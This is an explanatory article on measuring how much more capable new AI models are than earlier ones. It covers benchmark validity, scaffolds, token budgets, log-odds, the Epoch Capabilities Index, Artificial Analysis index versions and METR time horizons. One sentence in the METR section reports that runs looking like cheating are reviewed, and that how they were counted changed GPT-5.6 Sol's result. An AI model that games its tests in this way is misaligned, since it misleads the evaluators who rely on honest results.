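# How to judge how much better a new AI model is than its predecessors

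## What it means to say that a new model is more capable

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest models and replace them quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 that November and Opus 4.6 the following February. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in seven months. People call each step a generation, though no rule sets how large a step has to be, and the developer chooses the name. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, is subtitled "A new generation of intelligence".

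Most releases come with a claim that the new model is more capable than the old one, and people usually then argue about how much. The capability gain is the difference between what the two models can do. Nobody can observe it directly, so people infer it from how the models perform on particular tasks. Much of the disagreement over new models starts with that inference.

### What a benchmark measures

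Most published evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored by a fixed rule, that testers run on many models. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each, and the score is the share a model gets right. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, and a model solves one if its code passes automated tests.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is evidence of capability only once someone has defined what being capable at the task means. A single question in a broad knowledge test may require memory, command of language and several kinds of reasoning, so a higher total does not show which of them improved.

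Psychologists have long asked whether tests of personality and intelligence measure what they are named for, a question they call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics exam for school pupils. The exam forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score shows that a model can solve AIME problems, but it does not predict how the model would do with large, awkward numbers, which are harder for language models. The score alone is therefore not enough to show general mathematical ability.

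Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About half (53.4%) came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The review stops at 2024 and excludes tests that companies publish without peer review, so its findings may not apply to the newest ones. A partial check is whether scores on several tests of the same supposed ability correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) develops a statistical version of this check.

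### A score belongs to a whole set-up

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. To repair a program, it needs other software that shows it the files, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and decides when to stop. Engineers call this software the scaffold, or harness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that benchmarks AI models, reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

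*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of them in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. The six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the standard scaffold, so changing the scaffold raised Opus 4.5's score by about twice the gap between the first and sixth models. The paper concludes that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model among models of similar strength.

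That is too strong as a general rule. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success and the choice of model 2.7%, while differences between tasks accounted for most of the variation the experiment could explain. The scaffold mainly changed how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were used, and one model used twice as many per solved task in one scaffold as in another. Part of the disagreement may arise because these scaffolds were all general-purpose, whereas Anthropic builds Claude Code around its own models. The scaffold's effect also depends on the type of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models ranked in different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is full agreement, and found 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15, with a wide margin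 of error, on another.

Over several generations, improvements in the model add up to a large gain even when the scaffold stays the same. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that scores in one simple scaffold rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5. The best result for Opus 4.5 in any scaffold was Anthropic's own, 80.9%. The newer model therefore added 24 points, and the better scaffold about four more. The difference between scaffolds can be much larger. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of programming problems in one scaffold and 34% in another. Even a very large gain can safely be credited to the model only if the scaffold stayed the same.

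Testers also choose how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. Most developers now offer an effort setting for this, with levels such as low, high and max. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that switching reasoning on added 12.7 percentage points to GPT-5.4's score on multiple-choice questions, but only 2.1 to Claude Sonnet 4's. Once reasoning was on, raising the reasoning limit eightfold added about two points at most.

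On long tasks, the more important limit is the token budget, the total amount a model may read and write before the tester stops it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger budgets than usual. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about 12 points on average, although the study used only 12 of those problems and results varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, a much larger increase in budget made almost no difference. Newer models generally made better use of the large budgets, so testing every model with a small budget will tend to understate what the newest can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations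 at the same budgets, across a wide range of budget sizes.

A score published under one model's name can include another model's answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hands some requests on biology and cybersecurity to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, one testing firm counted the older model's answers in Fable 5's score, while another published two scores, one with those answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Faults in the computers running a test can also affect the score. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of faults in its own computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

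### Whether, how much, and compared with what trend

People who argue about a release are often answering different questions. The simplest is whether the new model is better at all. On a small benchmark, chance alone can make this hard to tell. Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and settings and got averages from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were too small to be statistically significant. A three-point lead on such a test therefore does not show that the new model is better, yet only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with error estimates or statistical tests.

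A new model can also be better at one thing and worse at another. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 59% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 40%. But on GDPval-AA v2, a test built from the work of 44 occupations and scored with a chess-style rating, Astra was about 45 points below Sol. Most people would call Astra better overall, but that judgment depends on how much they think each kind of work counts.

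How much better is a harder question, because the answer depends on the test and even on the arithmetic. Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher than Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages many tests, and The Decoder wondered whether so slim a gain justified twice the price. On individual programming tests, The Decoder reported much larger differences between the same two models:

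| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Growth in successes | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 69.2% | 80.3% | 16% | 36% |
| FrontierCode | 13.4% | 29.3% | 119% | 18% |

Fable 5 improved more on FrontierCode when measured by the proportional increase in successes, but more on SWE-Bench Pro when measured by the proportional reduction in failures. Both calculations are correct, so a developer or a critic can choose whichever supports their case.

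McFadyen and colleagues split the gain into parts instead of giving a single figure. They ask whether a newer model solves tasks that older ones could not, whether it solves a given task more consistently, and whether it needs fewer tokens to do so. Across six benchmarks, newer models solved more tasks on all six and became more consistent on five, but used fewer tokens on only four. For someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, greater consistency may matter more than a few newly solvable problems.

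Another question is whether the model is better than the past trend predicted. Models keep improving, so a large gain over a year-old predecessor may be only what the trend predicted, while a modest gain after six weeks may exceed it. Judging this requires a measure that stays comparable over years, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses many benchmarks to place models on one scale. The old and new models also need to have been tested in the same way.

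The second condition is easy to break. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is nearly three doublings, or about thirteen months of progress at the 4.7-month pace. A tester who gave a new model the larger budget but compared it with the trend from the smaller one could therefore see an extra year of progress even if the model was on trend.

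### Better than which model?

Each of these answers also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* compares Opus 5 with several earlier models. Opus 5 looks like a large improvement over Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model, which had the same price. It more than doubled that model's score on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering. But Fable 5 was already on sale at twice the price, and Anthropic says Opus 5 "comes close to" it. On one programming test, Opus 5's score at maximum effort was within 0.5% of Fable 5's best. Opus 5 remained far behind Mythos 5, another earlier Anthropic model, at turning software flaws into working attacks.

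A customer who pays for Opus every month should care about the first comparison, since it shows what they gain without paying more. Somebody who wants to know how far Anthropic has pushed the limits of AI should compare Opus 5 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On many tasks, Opus 5 provides a level of ability that already existed, but at a lower price.

The size of a gain also depends on whether a new model is compared with its developer's older models or with rivals' models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than its GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index but tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so OpenAI had made clear progress without raising the best available score. (Early coverage of the index, such as OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, described Astra's performance as similar to Sol's. Artificial Analysis was revising the index around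 that time and announced version 4.2 on September 4.) A claim about a capability gain is incomplete unless it names the older model, and developers naturally favour comparisons that flatter their new model when they announce it.

### Tests or use

Some people would trust only standard tests, and they have good reasons. Every model gets the same tasks and the same marking, and other people can repeat the run. Epoch AI, for example, uses consistent, documented settings for all the models it tests itself. A test score also doesn't depend on the tester's mood or on whether they have just read an exciting announcement. Developers don't seem to invent their scores, either. When Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported with its own runs, most agreed closely. But that check covers only one simple benchmark, on which the set-up matters much less than it does for long tasks.

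To make their case, defenders of tests would have to show that when scores rise, models get correspondingly better at the kinds of work people want done, and that this remains true after developers have spent months trying to raise those scores.

The opposite view is that only use on real work reveals what a model is worth. Its supporters point out that tests are narrow. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise most tests of AI agents for covering a single field, such as coding or law. Developers also optimise for whatever the tests reward. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that the industry is much better at raising scores than at designing tests worth scoring well on. Some tests are saturated, meaning that scores have little or no room left to rise. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored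 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench. Other tests are contaminated, meaning that their questions appear in a model's training data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that even a technically sound score does not always mean that a model is useful in practice.

This side would also have to show that users can tell a more capable model from one that is merely faster, more agreeable or new, and that the users who give their opinions are representative of the rest. It would also need a way to combine the judgments of a lawyer and a programmer who gave the model entirely different work. Anthropic's page on Opus 5 quotes more than twenty early customers, all of them pleased, which is to be expected because Anthropic chose the quotes. Several of them support their praise with a percentage from an in-house test, so part of the evidence from "real work" is another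 benchmark, which outsiders cannot inspect. And when the public cannot use a model, as with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, there are very few users to ask.

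## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, averaged over 25 trials (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026, *Frontier Lag*). Two months after that model's release, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported 93.9% on the same test. The gain is 13.1 percentage points, or about 65 more of the 500 problems. Most people report gains in percentage points, which are a poor unit for comparing them.

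The significance of a one-point gain depends on the starting score. On a 500-problem benchmark, a model that scores 40% has 300 problems left to solve, some of them only slightly beyond its ability, while a model that scores 81% has fewer than 100 left, and they tend to be the hardest. A model that scores 94% cannot gain 13 points, however much it improves. Progress can also be measured by the failure rate, which fell by about two thirds, from 19.2% to 6.1%, when the score rose from 80.8% to 93.9%. But this measure exaggerates changes near the top of the scale, where a model that goes from 98% to 99% halves its failures by solving five more problems.

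Statisticians often use log-odds instead, which treat successes and failures alike. The odds are the number of successes per failure, which is 4.2 for Opus 4.6 (80.8 divided by 19.2) and 15.4 for Mythos Preview. The log-odds are the natural logarithms of those numbers, 1.437 and 2.734, so the gain is 1.30, the same as going from 50% to 79%. Rising the same 13.1 points from 40% to 53.1% would be a gain of only 0.53.

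Log-odds have their own weakness near the top of a benchmark, where they depend heavily on the highest attainable score. Benchmarks often contain faulty tasks, such as problems whose automated tests reject correct solutions. If such faults cap the attainable score on SWE-bench Verified at 95%, Opus 4.6 fell 14.2 points short of the maximum and Mythos Preview 1.1 points short. The gain in log-odds between the same two scores is then 2.7, about twice as large as with a maximum of 100%.

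| Assumed highest possible score | Odds, Opus 4.6 | Odds, Mythos Preview | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 | 15.4 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 5.7 | 85 | 2.7 |
| 94% | 6.1 | 939 | 5.0 |

This benchmark shows that Mythos Preview is better at these problems, but it cannot show how much better, because nobody knows the true cap to within a point.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Every benchmark has this problem at the top of its range and a similar one at the bottom, where weak models all score zero. One remedy is to join many benchmarks of different difficulty into a single long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a way to do this, and Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method rests on one formula:

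score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, both measured on the same scale. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%.

The slope, α_b, sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if it is 3. A steep slope means the tasks are all about equally hard, so models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a short stretch of the scale.

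Under this formula, the log-odds of a score equal α_b(C_m − D_b), so a new model's gain in log-odds over an older one is its gain in capability multiplied by the benchmark's slope, α_b. A log-odds gain of 1.30 on SWE-bench Verified would mean a gain of 0.65 units of capability if the slope were 2, and 0.325 if it were 4. The slope cannot be estimated from the two scores alone, so Ho and colleagues needed the scores of many models on many benchmarks.

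Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI ran a few of the benchmarks itself, with consistent settings, and took the rest of the scores from outside sources whose settings vary. The gaps in the data do little harm as long as the benchmarks have models in common. If models that took both an old test and a new one scored 90% on the old and 20% on the new, the new test must be harder, and the fit can estimate by how much. A model that took only new tests can then be compared with one that took only old tests. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because they would share too few benchmarks with other models.

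A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, predicts all the scores, and adjusts its estimates to minimize the sum of the squared errors plus a small penalty for extreme values. The fit doesn't use release dates, so if capability rises steadily over time, that pattern isn't built into the method.

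The scores alone do not completely determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions would stay the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes would also leave the predictions the same. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019, to 0 and its slope to 1. The zero point is a convention, like zero degrees Celsius, and only differences between models are meaningful.

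### How well the scale fits

The fitted S-shaped curves account for about 86% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.864). Straight lines with a floor at 0% and a ceiling at 100% fit about as well (R² = 0.868), so the data do not show that the S-shape is correct. The choice matters most for scores near 0% or 100%, where the two shapes differ.

Among models that were the best available when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time human experts take. They used about 60% of the models with published time horizons to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, then tested the line on the rest and got an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks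 usually predicted time horizons less well, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than guessing the average.

The scale's agreement with time horizons is good evidence that it captures more than the quirks of individual tests. It is weaker evidence about real work, because time horizons also come from tests, most of them in software. If the scale rises by 0.55 units a year, the fitted line implies that the time horizon doubles about every four months.

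In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimated capability from a different set of test results with a similar one-number model, and checked the estimates against what developers bought on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. An AI model's share of spending fell at about the rate they predicted from how fast its rivals' capability grew and how strongly buyers responded to capability. Buyers there can switch models very easily, so the result may not hold for large companies with long contracts.

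### Turning index points into months

GPT-5's capability score of 2.65 in the paper means nothing to most people. Dividing the gap between two models' scores by the yearly trend converts it into the time, in months, that the frontier usually takes to advance that far, which is easier to grasp. The release dates in the table come from Epoch AI.

| GPT-5 (2.65) compared with | Capability | Gap | Months of trend | Months between releases |
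|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.51 | 0.14 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 0.56 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 1.05 | 23 | 29 |

How large an improvement GPT-5 seems therefore depends on the model it is compared with. It represented about three months' worth of progress over o3, released nearly four months earlier, but a year's worth over GPT-4.5, its predecessor by version number, released five months earlier. GPT-4.5 understated what OpenAI had already achieved, because it lacked the extended reasoning of o1 and scored below it (2.28) despite coming out later. OpenAI had delivered most of that year's worth of progress before GPT-5 came out.

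On this scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0 units, larger than the 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even though many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had grown used to the improvements through the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they also warn that their data on the oldest models are sparse.

Epoch AI publishes the ECI on a rescaled version of this scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 24 ECI points. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, GPT-5's 2.9-point lead over o3 equals about two and a half months of frontier progress, and its 12.4-point lead over GPT-4.5 equals about ten and a half months. The estimates have held up well after another year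 of models and benchmarks.

These estimates are still rough. The 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so GPT-5's lead over it could be anywhere from about one to four months. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 is between nine and thirteen months.

A gap in months also depends on the pace of progress used to calculate it, so it is meaningless unless the trend is named. Ho and colleagues found a possible break in April 2024, when the trend rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 would be 19 months at the slower pace but only 10 at the faster one. Their test for breaks often gives false alarms, detecting an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. But Epoch AI later found a similar speed-up with more data, and in September 2026 it estimated progress among models without extended reasoning at only 6 points a year.

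Used with care, the unit lets us compare different kinds of gaps. Epoch AI calculates that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Gringras and Salahshoor used the ECI to check how up to date academic studies of AI are. In the median paper, the models tested were 10.45 points below the best available at the time, or about nine months behind at the recent pace. Among papers that gave their test dates, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

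### One number for many abilities

The formula gives each model a single capability, as though a model that is better at mathematics were always better at programming and at reading images too. Ho and colleagues know this assumption is false and made it for simplicity. In their results, for example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of recognising where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

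Epoch AI therefore also calculates separate indices for particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, however, it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so a programmer who chose by the general index would have picked the weaker model for programming.

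A model can therefore move up the index by improving a great deal in one field or slightly in all of them. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 30 benchmarks for AI agents and found that scores had improved fastest in programming, while tests of office work remained the hardest. An index with many programming and mathematics tests will rise faster than one made mostly of office tasks, and Ho and colleagues accept that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

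The scale also leaves out speed and price, which affect how good a model seems to the people who use it.

### Does the choice of benchmarks matter?

Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, each time leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the long-run pace does not depend on any particular benchmark.

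Estimates of the gain from one model to the next are less reliable. In another check, Ho and colleagues separated the benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements from the rest. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the capability scale when measured with the reported benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant and is small compared with several years of progress, but it is nearly as large as GPT-5's lead over o3.

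Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, shows that a stable ranking of models does not guarantee stable distances between them. To measure how quickly AI is getting cheaper for a given level of quality, Zhu estimated each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark scores, mostly from Epoch AI's collection, using a formula close to the one above. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones, and six of these showed signs of possible contamination. When Zhu removed the six, the ranking hardly changed (the correlation between old and new was 0.998), but the distances between the models did. Under two of the three statistical methods, the contribution of rising capability to the fall in prices shrank to about half. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been chance.

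Zhu's result is a serious warning for anyone who quotes a capability gain, because a gain is a distance on the scale. The result does not apply directly to the ECI, because the two fits treat errors differently. Ho and colleagues minimise errors in percentage points, so a two-point error counts the same at 98% as at 50%. Zhu measures errors in log-odds, which gives far more weight to small differences near 100%, where a few faulty or leaked questions can distort the fit most.

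Krsteski and colleagues estimated capability from the results of individual tasks, and their ranking agreed fairly well with the ECI's, at 0.84. They used only agent benchmarks, some of which the ECI also includes, so this is reasonable agreement about the order of the models, but it doesn't show whether the two methods agree on how far apart the models are.

### Wide errors at the frontier

The index's estimates are least certain for the newest models. A strong model scores near the ceiling on most older benchmarks, where the curve relating capability to score is almost flat. A one-point error at a score of 95% shifts the estimated capability about five times as much as the same error at 50%. The hardest benchmarks could give better information, but few models do well on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

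The published intervals show the effect. GPT-5.1's is 2.3 points wide (148.6 to 150.8), while Claude Fable 5's is 6.4 points wide (159.3 to 165.8), equal to more than five months of progress at the trend rate. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI sets GPT-5 to exactly 150 in every refit, and uncertainty grows with distance from that score. Anthropic fits its own version of the index with internal results and has the same difficulty. Most benchmarks were too easy to place Claude Mythos Preview precisely, as hugobowne notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

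Claims that a model is ahead of trend need an even wider margin of error. When Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, it scored 162.48 against a trend value of 161.95, which put it about two weeks ahead. But Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model on that date went up to 166.9, so a model would have had to be about four months ahead of trend to score above it.

Scores can also change after publication, even for models that nobody has retested, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results come in. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.06 points in the data of September 1, 2026, and 162 in Lee's comparison with GPT-6 Astra. One point is about a month of progress at the trend rate, so the scores in a comparison should come from the same version of the data.

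### Which score counts for a model

A model often has several scores on the same benchmark because testers have tried different settings. Ho and colleagues keep the highest, with good reason, since they want to measure what a model can do and poor settings can hide it. But the highest of many results also benefits most from luck. Applied to Epoch AI's varied runs of one model on GPQA-Diamond, this rule would keep the 80% score and discard the 74%. Testers try more settings on famous new models than on minor ones, so the rule may favour the models whose gains are most in dispute.

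Developers can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges in its explanation of the index that this could bias scores upwards. It offsets this with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. Even so, Zhu traced 26% of the scores to the model's own developer, and 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones.

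Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results to score a model, which is a low bar when the developer chose which four to release.

### Artificial Analysis and its changing scale

Artificial Analysis avoids some of these problems with a simpler method, which is to run the same tests on every model itself and average the results. Developers can't leave out bad results, and anybody can follow the calculation. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index has nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge). Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in those categories, for an overall score of 26.0.

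However, the average has the same faults as percentage points, and it does not account for difficulty. When the leading models approach the top of the tests, Artificial Analysis has to replace the tests and start a new scale. VentureBeat explains that Artificial Analysis did this in version 4.0 to leave room for future improvement. Models that had not changed then received very different scores.

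In the before-and-after figures, the version 3.0 scores come from Aigazine and the version 4.0 scores from The Decoder. LMLearning's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) preserves a copy of the later 4.0 rankings. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the version 4.1 scores in June. For Claude Opus 5, DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the score at launch, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the score after an update in August.

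| Change of version | Model | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 |
| 4.1 to 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 63 |

A reader who compared the published scores without checking the index versions would conclude that Opus models got much worse between 4.5 (70 points) and 4.8 (56 points). A new version can also change how models rank. Gemini 3 Pro was three points ahead of Opus 4.5 on version 3.0 and one point behind it on version 4.0. Even in the minor August update, Artificial Analysis introduced better grading models and a newer edition of one test. Opus 5's score then rose by two points, a gap that people would readily discuss between rival models.

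The index is good for comparing models within one version, but comparisons over time need a link between versions. Zhang, Zhang and Xu therefore built their own capability scale from Artificial Analysis's individual test results. A quicker way is to find models that appear in both versions and see how much their scores changed.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of the index with 65 points. This score can't be compared with the 63 points Opus 5 had in August, because the two are on different scales. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach its score, and generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model. Neither that index nor the ECI lowers a model's score for time, cost or token use.

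### Where the leading models stand on the ECI

On September 1, 2026, the five highest scores belonged to two companies:

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 9 | 158.9 | 156.4 to 161.4 |

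The top four models are within a point and a half of each other, which is little more than a month of progress at the trend rate. Their intervals overlap almost completely, so the table gives no good reason to prefer one of them to another. By the end of August the trend line had risen to 165, but no model had beaten Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, which brought the frontier back to the trend line.

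In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) named those two newer models as the leaders on the ECI. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to the middle of that month, reaches 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. A new leader's score anywhere in that range, which covers about eight months of progress, would not be clear evidence that the pace had changed.

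## Measuring progress by how long tasks take people

A reader can't tell from an ECI score of 165 what a model can do, because the scale's zero and unit are set by convention. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. In a comparison by Understanding AI, GPT-2 could complete programming tasks that take people about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take them about three hours, 5,400 times as long.

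METR calls this measure the time horizon and usually reports it for a 50% success rate. It refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would.

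Training a simple classifier takes people about 45 minutes. Writing custom code for graphics chips to run a trade-execution program, without changing what the program does, takes about eight hours. METR could not get usable human times for every task, so an expert set the time for 29% of them, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians.

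METR then uses a small practice set to choose a scaffold, gives the model six independent runs at each task in the main set, and scores the results with software. People review any runs that look like cheating. How METR counts those runs can greatly change the result, as it found with GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a task takes people and p is the model's chance of completing it, so the left side is the log-odds of success. A stronger model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. METR estimates α and β for each model, then uses them to find the task lengths at which its chance of success is 50% and 80%.

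Suppose that doubling the length of a task halves a model's odds of success, and that its 50% horizon is four hours. Its odds are then 1 to 1 on a four-hour task, 2 to 1 on a two-hour task and 4 to 1 on a one-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is one hour. On a 16-hour task, its odds are 1 to 4, or a 20% chance.

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length can still be consistent on many individual tasks. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and looked at its runs on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

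### How a few long tasks move the estimate

Imagine a suite with ten one-hour tasks, ten four-hour tasks and five 16-hour tasks. A model solves all the one-hour tasks and eight of the four-hour ones. If doubling the length still halves the odds, the best-fitting curve is the one that predicts as many successes as the model actually had. The model's horizon then depends on how it does on the five long tasks:

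| 16-hour tasks solved | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 9.6 hours |
| 1 of 5 | 12.4 hours |
| 2 of 5 | 16.4 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 22.6 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 33.1 hours |
| 5 of 5 | 54.5 hours |

Solving four of the long tasks instead of two doubles the estimated horizon. The suite has so few long tasks that even a large change in the horizon barely changes the predicted number of successes. One or two extra successes therefore imply a large change in the horizon. If the suite had fifty 16-hour tasks and the model solved 20 of them, solving one more would add less than an hour to the estimate.

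An error in the human times has a similar effect. If the long tasks actually take people 32 hours each, the model that solved three of them has a horizon of 31 hours, not 23.

### The ceiling of the early-2026 suite

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged METR's task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

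The extra tasks lowered the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But models were improving faster than METR could add tasks, and the next Opus model was already hard to measure. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

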